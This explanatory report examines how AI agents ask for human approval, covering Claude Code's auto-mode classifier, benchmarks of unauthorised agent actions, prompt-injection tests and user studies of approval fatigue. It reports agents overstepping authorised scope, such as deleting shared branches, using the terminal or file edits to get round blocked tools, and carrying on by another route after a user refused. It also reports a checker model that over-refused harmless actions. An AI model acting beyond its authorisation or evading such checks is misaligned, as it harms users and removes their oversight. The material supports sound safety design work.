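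Google's browser agent combines fixed checks with the model's judgement. According to Google's Chrome security team in December 2025, Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical sites, or signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent should pause and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. The site check works even if the model misjudges the page, but it covers only sites on Google's list.

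### What companies put into production

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Fifteen required approval of individual actions, 16 had configurable boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 had rules written by users. Many systems had more than one of these. The boundaries varied widely. Aider, a coding tool, had no sandbox, while Codex worked in a container without network access.

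None of the 21 systems used a model to check each action against the user's original request or asked users to label which data sources they trust, though both ideas are popular with researchers. The survey also found no production system that adjusted its prompts to the risk of each action, an approach it describes as the only principled remedy for approval fatigue.

That last finding may already be out of date. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" does roughly this, Auto-review screens commands in Codex, and Anthropic's coding agent has an automatic classifier. The survey may have used a stricter definition, but companies are moving towards asking users less often and using software to determine when to ask.

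Wang, Li and Tian treat the popularity of human approval as evidence that it is more reliable than automated checking. This is weak evidence, because a permission prompt is easy to build and shifts some of the blame to the user if something goes wrong, so companies would have reasons to ship one even if it worked badly. By the survey's own account, users become "OK-button machines", since one coding task can produce dozens of prompts. Its stronger argument is that a request like "fix this bug" doesn't contain everything the user wants or would object to, and no model can recover the missing information.

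### Emailing a file to a new recipient

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a signed contract to a new accountant, whose address is in a recent email. The agent has to read the contract, find the address and send the message. The main danger is that the agent will send the contract to the wrong address, either because it picked the wrong person or because an attacker planted a false address. The table also includes Unify, a smaller vendor whose assistant lets the user set each tool to "Allow", "Ask every time" or "Block".

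| Platform | Where it asks | What the user sees | Who can remove the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a mail app | Before sending, under the two strictest settings; by default, if ChatGPT rates the email as higher-risk | A confirmation dialog | The user or a workspace administrator, where the app supports "Allow all actions" |
| ChatGPT agent on a webmail page | Before clicking "Send", if the model applies its policy | A question in the chat, with the draft open to review | OpenAI, which writes the policy |
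| An agent built on Amazon Bedrock | Before the send function, if the developer turned on user confirmation | Whatever the developer builds from the function's name and arguments | The developer |
| Unify | Before the send tool, if it is set to "Ask every time", the default for risky tools | A request for approval | The user |

ChatGPT's "Always ask" would add a prompt before the agent read the contract from a connected app, but that wouldn't help much because the user wants the agent to read it. A prompt just before the agent sends the email is more useful, provided the address is easy to see. Operator's system card shows a good example, in which the agent named the recipient, said it had drafted the email and asked whether to send it. However, the model writes that question, so the draft on the page is better evidence of where the email will go.

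Neither ChatGPT nor Unify has a standard setting for new recipients. A user who sets Unify's send tool to "Allow" to avoid approving emails to colleagues also stops getting prompts for emails to strangers. ChatGPT may take the recipient into account when it rates the risk, but the user can't set that as a rule through the four permission levels.

Bedrock's return of control can handle this case. The developer's code receives the address before anything is sent, compares it with the user's contacts and prompts the user only if it is new. The prompt can show the full address and the file name, and the code can cancel if the user doesn't answer. But the developer has to write all of this, and another developer using the same service could send the contract without asking anyone.

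## Claude Code: from permission prompts to an automatic classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs terminal commands on the user's machine. It originally asked for confirmation before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this a safe default but acknowledged that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers avoided the prompts by using a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which runs everything unchecked.

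In March 2026 Anthropic offered an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It began as a preview for the Team plan and became available to all users in July. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and published several tests to justify the change.

### Who kept manual approval

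In August, manual approval remained the default for enterprise customers and for developers who pay for Claude through Anthropic's API or use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) said this would give administrators time to review the change.

Since 28 September, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone has configured another mode (Anthropic, 2026). In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

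Manual approval therefore now applies mostly where a user or administrator has chosen it. Administrators can set it as the starting mode or turn auto mode off. Some users also switch back to it for particular tasks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who runs several sessions in auto mode but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews other people's code for him.

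### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of the checks:

1. Claude Code applies the standing rules that the user or administrator has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, and an "ask" rule produces a permission prompt even in auto mode.
2. It lets through reads and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most terminal commands and calls to outside tool servers.
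4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could sway it to approve an action it should block. It also doesn't receive tool results, where a prompt injection would usually arrive. AWS had warned that a model reading the same untrusted text as the agent could be manipulated in the same way, and this design largely avoids that risk.

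The drawback is that the classifier may not have enough information to identify what a command refers to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that cancels "job abc123". If the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

By default, the classifier should block commands that run freshly downloaded code, send sensitive data externally, delete cloud storage in bulk, deploy to production or destroy files that existed before the session. It should allow routine work, such as installing software the project already lists. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. According to Anthropic, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

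If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the block can be lost if compaction removes the instruction, as it apparently did with Yue's. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Claude Code returns to permission prompts after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, where no user can respond, Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached either limit, but by September it refused the action and let Claude keep working. Scheduled tasks make unattended runs common. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) notes that these tasks run with access to every account the user has connected and that a classifier may be the only thing approving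 their actions.

### What Anthropic found about its users

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence of that, since most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they clearly read some things, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

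Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure directly how much attention people pay to permission prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

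| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. The table also shows that the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave it running for longer, so the design of its test matters. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also the easiest kind for a classifier to detect. Each tester saw only one such command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw it. If people who clicked faster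 were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for part of the drop.

These problems make 13.6% an uncertain estimate of how people behave on their own projects, but they probably don't explain a gap of more than six to one. Independent user studies help narrow the uncertainty.

The results also don't carry over directly to payments or email. A payment prompt is easier to read than a terminal command, and most people make far fewer payments than a coding agent runs commands. Users may therefore stay more attentive to payment prompts, but this study can't confirm that.

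### False alarms and misses

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested both on real tool calls by its employees and on dangerous actions:

| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
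| Real cases of overreach, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic could have kept the miss rate lower by blocking one ordinary call in 12, but chose not to. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since it represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

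In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for human review of critical infrastructure.

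Anthropic's August post adds three more tests. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks, so Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to those.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. This is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even with no checks. Auto-review made a bigger difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

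The third test used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the only comparison based on real damage, but users chose their own mode, and those who picked auto may have had different habits or less risky work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

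### Outside tests with vague instructions

The worst results for auto mode come from AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 software operations tasks in which the user's goal is clear but its limits aren't. The tasks include cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to test auto mode soon after its launch. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

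Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't check edits to files in the project folder, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers then added to each request one sentence stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had each checker judge the same actions again.

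| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved, original run | Authorised actions blocked, original run | Approved wrongly, limits stated | Blocked wrongly, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

In the original run, none of the checkers was significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one. This is mainly because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker could have known, for instance, that the user meant only their own files. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17% or measure the miss rate in ordinary work.

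Using a better model as the checker has limits. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. However, Opus refused all of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits helped the agents as well as the checkers. When the three products repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an unauthorised action. This is a best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will forget to state some limits. A permission prompt could make up for that, but only if it shows who owns the files and the user reads it.

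The tests also measured the effect of hiding tool results from the classifier. In a common version of the check, run with nine models, the checkers missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations even when the request stated the limits, because the command contained only a job number. They missed 4% when they could read the earlier results showing who owned each job. Those results contained no injected text, so the experiment measures how much detection Anthropic's design loses by hiding them, but not how much protection against injection it gains.

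### When a prompt is worth its cost

A permission prompt is worth showing if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the person catches a harmful action, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the loss from interrupting the person. The expected loss is p × L without a prompt and p × (1 − d) × L + c with one, so a prompt reduces the expected loss when p × d × L > c.

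In the table below, d comes from Anthropic's tester study. The other inputs are illustrative: a $5,000 loss, a $0.17 interruption (ten seconds of someone's time at about $60 an hour), and two guesses at how often an action is harmful.

| Chance of harm (p) | Chance of catching it (d) | Expected saving | Worth $0.17? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $0.68 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $0.25 | Yes, narrowly |
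| 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $0.068 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $0.025 | No |

Asking even an inattentive person can be worthwhile if the action is risky enough. If the person has a 13.6% chance of catching a harmful action (d), asking breaks even when one action in 4,000 is harmful. At 5%, it breaks even at about one in 1,500. Most terminal commands are probably safer than that, which supports Anthropic's decision to no longer ask about every one. When harm is rarer, a prompt can still be justified if the possible loss is larger. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the person has a 5% chance of catching it, the loss would have to exceed $34,000.

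The table compares using a prompt with having no check. A prompt is worth much less if a classifier has already approved the action. Anthropic's testers caught only six of 1,053 commands that the classifier had allowed. If one action in 1,000 causes harm and the loss is $5,000, a prompt after the classifier would save about three cents per action. The loss would need to be around $30,000 for that prompt to be worthwhile. A second check by a person therefore makes sense for production systems and large transfers, but not for routine commands.

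The condition leaves out the cost of refusing a safe action. It also treats each prompt as independent, which ignores approval fatigue.

### Why more prompts can protect less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models that effect. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach a capacity of C prompts. After that, each further prompt lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

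**reliability after n prompts = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 prompts and an agent takes 100 actions, five of them dangerous. If the software prompts the reviewer only for the 25 that look riskiest, and these include four of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all four. If it prompts for all 100, the reviewer is fully reliable for only the first 25, and average reliability falls to about 56%. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the reviewer then catches about 2.8 of the five.

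Turan ran the model on 125 labelled agent actions, using a language model to score how risky each one was and varying the score that triggered a prompt:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

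The best shares of actions to ask about are high because two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous or needed approval. In ordinary coding, where nearly everything is safe, the model's best shares would be much lower. The result also depends on how well the software's risk scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones. If the scores were no better than chance, asking less often would just leave more dangerous actions unchecked.

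An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a policy that required confirmation for 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that required confirmation for 26% still caught it every time after 50, and began to fail only after about 100.

These results all come from simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the finding that too many prompts backfire follows from that assumption. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable, which is unrealistic, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. But their catch rate did fall over time, as the model assumes. If the prompts themselves caused the decline, a user who has already answered 50 prompts about safe commands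 is less than a third as likely to catch a dangerous one as a user near the start of a session.

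## Experiments on people who approve an agent's actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Those who wrote standing rules for the agent let through more overreach (actions outside the task the user gave the agent) than those who answered a prompt for every action. Standing rules seem like a natural remedy for approval fatigue because a person who forbids deletions once doesn't have to refuse them 50 times.

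### Three ways to supervise the same day

Participants in Yan's experiment supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Everyone saw the same 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model had judged each action beforehand. The model let eight run and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group began by setting four standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

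| | Approval of every action (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Own standing rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the time saved was small and could have been due to chance.

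Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision for later. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing they needed. They couldn't have known that, since they wrote the rules before seeing the day's actions.

This group did worse than people who had no rules because it approved a larger share of the overreach it was asked about, not because its rules put off the decision. Its "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and it approved 133 of them (67%). At the 40% approval rate of people who saw every action, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as they did. People who had set rules may have felt protected by them and relaxed when the prompts came, but Yan didn't test this. All three groups felt about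 equally in control.

Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which could have biased the comparison. Among the randomly assigned participants alone, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was 25 points, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes welcome overreach. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would be glad of. Approving a public post saying that they were travelling is harder to defend, but 15 of the 31 people with standing rules who got that prompt did so, compared with 7 of the 34 who had to approve every action individually. Yan had also asked participants beforehand about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with standing rules had said "never" and later got a prompt, and in 24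 of those they approved. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, but it's unlikely that all 24 approvals were carefully considered.

Automated review worked almost as well as requiring approval for every action, with eight fewer prompts, so little was lost by leaving out the prompts about harmless actions. But it didn't make people noticeably stricter about the remaining prompts. The model only chose which actions to ask about, and a person made every refusal, so this wasn't a test of Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks an action without asking.

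### Rules that people are willing to make

Yan's categories may have been too broad to commit to. "Delete something" covered both a duplicate itinerary and an old work timesheet, so "allow" risked losing the timesheet and "never" kept the agent from deleting the duplicate.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a system whose permission prompts offer narrower choices. If an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices, an ordinary prompt offers "Allow" and "Always Allow", and "Always Allow" lets the search tool read any folder from then on. ConLeash offers to always allow searches of that file or of that folder. It stores the choice as a limit on where data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does to it. Later calls within the limit run without a prompt, while a search of the user's home directory triggers a new one.

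Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, which offered narrower options, and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt because an earlier choice covered them. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

So people seem willing to decide in advance when the rule is narrow and they have a real case in front of them, and Yan's participants had neither. The trial is much weaker evidence on safety, because Li and colleagues tested their own system and don't report whether people approved fewer harmful actions with it. Participants may also have been more careful than usual. Before the trial, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet they rarely chose it when shown ordinary prompts during the trial.

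The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions through several permission systems. Of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had first agreed to, ConLeash caught 278 and an "Always Allow" permission for a whole tool caught none. The researchers used their own definition of going too far, which favours ConLeash, but "Always Allow" caught none because it doesn't check any more calls to a tool once the user has approved it.

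Participants could also write limits in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 they wrote. The other three were too vague to enforce. One was "don't touch my photos", which could forbid viewing them, moving them or only deleting them.

Software could instead try to predict what a person would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an assistant could share in various situations. They then predicted each person's further answers from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when they kept only the most confident predictions, but this left about three-quarters of the decisions unpredicted. A cautious system would have to ask the user about those.

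### Sorting tools by what they do

Yan sorted every action in the experiment into a category by hand, so sorting errors couldn't affect the results. A real product would have to sort tools automatically, and Yan tested how well a language model does this.

Three people labelled 120 tools from Model Context Protocol servers by the kinds of action each could perform. The set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. The model read each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan refined its instructions on 20 tools and tested it on the other 100:

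- The model's labels matched the human ones exactly for 69.0% of the tools.
- They matched on the main action for 90.0%.

The second figure overstates the model's performance because it ignores missing secondary labels. A tool that mainly edits records but can also delete them would count as a match even if the model overlooked deletion, which may be the action the user wanted to control.

Yan then simulated a user who answers "never" to each kind of action in turn. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category, and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. This helped so little because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. Yet when Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five got different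 action labels on different runs.

If a rule requiring confirmation of every deletion relied on such labels, a product could follow it for every tool labelled as destructive and still let one deleting tool in seven run without a prompt. The rate would probably be lower for an ordinary set of tools, but it could be higher for tools with dishonest descriptions, which Yan didn't test.

The three human annotators agreed with one another much better, scoring 0.88 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The categories therefore seem clear enough, and the difficulty lies in applying them automatically. A standards body could publish a set of tools that people have labelled and test whether a client asks for confirmation before using the tools that require it.

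Even perfect labels would not show what a general-purpose tool does on a particular call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them. In 77, an agent could use the terminal to do something its built-in tools were restricted from doing. In 52, a filter judged a command by its text and missed what it did to the files. The researchers conclude that the check belongs in the filesystem, where software can detect which file a command is about to read or change, however the command is written.

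### How closely developers read permission prompts

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while a single coding task can produce dozens. In two surveys from autumn 2026, software practitioners described how they cope with that many.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer; about 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike.

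In the survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they hadn't expected. A rule that requires confirmation only for high-risk actions would fit people's habit of paying more attention to riskier requests.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably review its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not significant. Code review can't substitute for reviewing actions, because a command that reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

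The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes any developer who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action with little or no checking. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers were right to be more careful with sensitive files, but 21% is still high when those files can contain passwords and keys.

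Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear more of these stories and approve more prompts, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that warnings or training would be a poor substitute for better approval prompts.

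These are all self-reports from people who volunteered or were paid a few dollars. The second survey received 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. People probably also overstate how careful they are, given how few dangerous commands the testers refused in Anthropic's experiment.

People approved requests out of habit before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. It also cites a large 2013 field study of browser security warnings, which found that a warning's design strongly affected whether it worked.

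Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often by turning the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.) These figures aren't accident rates, because people don't file public reports about disasters that a prompt prevented. Removing unnecessary prompts would address only the first problem, automatic approval.

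Past approvals may also be a poor guide to what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that learned from those clicks, as a permission predictor might, would learn to repeat careless approvals. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a user who rejects one command may object to that command or to the whole approach. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limit or got around it.

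### What a prompt has to show

The second failure is an uninformative prompt, which can leave even an attentive person unable to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so the user learns almost nothing from seeing the exact command.

Sometimes the missing information lies in earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent that the external auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. A prompt that describes only the current call cannot reveal this problem.

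Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated limits:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
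| Also the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last design showed the user's original limit word for word, along with the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It highlighted the earlier steps that supported this statement and left the decision to the person. A separate monitor, which records every tool call and tracks which files were used to make others, generated the statement without relying on the agent's own account.

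Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the plain log was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two designs did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

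People took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description. That delay would be intolerable if it came with every terminal command, but it would hardly matter before an agent sends a contract to a stranger. With the better prompts, people also refused a few more legitimate requests, but far too few to explain the drop in unsafe approvals.

Participants always saw correct statements of consequences, but the accuracy of such statements depends on the monitor that produces them. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions without human involvement, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small open model and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, the agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Software can evidently enforce some limits without asking anyone. Hossain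 and colleagues suggest using people where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide, which would mean fewer but harder prompts.

Attackers can exploit permission prompts too, and Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### When to ask

The obvious time to ask for confirmation is just before an irreversible action, but it's less clear when a person should check a long task of small, correctable steps, such as filling a shopping cart.

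Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared a single check at the end with checks partway through. They placed the intermediate checks using a model that minimises expected total time, based on estimates of how likely each step is to go wrong, how long a check takes, and how long the user and agent would need to find an error and redo the work. The model adds checks when steps are unreliable or repairs are slow, and uses fewer when the checks themselves take longer.

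In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, the intermediate checks cut the average time for a task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. The checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent made an early error and by about 2% when the error came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

How often to ask for confirmation also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. In the model, each step in the shopping task was right 87.5% of the time, so the agent would complete all eight steps correctly only about a third of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it would do so 92% of the time, and many of the checks would be unnecessary. Agents have improved a great deal since this experiment, so its schedule of checks is out of date, but the reasoning still applies to any task where an early mistake spoils everything after it.

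Zhou and colleagues measured time rather than harm, and their method assumes that the user can have the work redone, which often isn't possible. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the damage with a known outcome was permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. A review at the end would have come too late for many of these users.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user has reviewed them. The agent can run a command, see which files changed and undo the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting the user's decision.

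Reversibility is therefore partly a design choice. A platform that holds back deletions could let the user confirm them together at the end, while one that deletes immediately needs to ask first. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo disclosing a password. Sent emails and completed payments raise the same problem.

If people review an agent's work only at the end, they may miss errors because the work looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed. When the agent introduced an error and the checks still passed, they often missed it and remained confident. The experiment tested how people judge finished work, not whether they approve actions, but people may glance over a batch of pending deletions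 just as quickly. The review screen would have to draw attention to the unusual ones.

### Where the findings agree and how far they carry

The evidence is most consistent on the content of approval requests. People make better decisions when they can see what an action will do, and seeing the exact command is often not enough. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were also less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Showing more information has limits, though, since 42% of respondents in the other survey said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload.

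The results favour asking the user before any irreversible action and checking a long task early if mistakes would spread. Users can review changes at the end if the software can hold them back or undo them.

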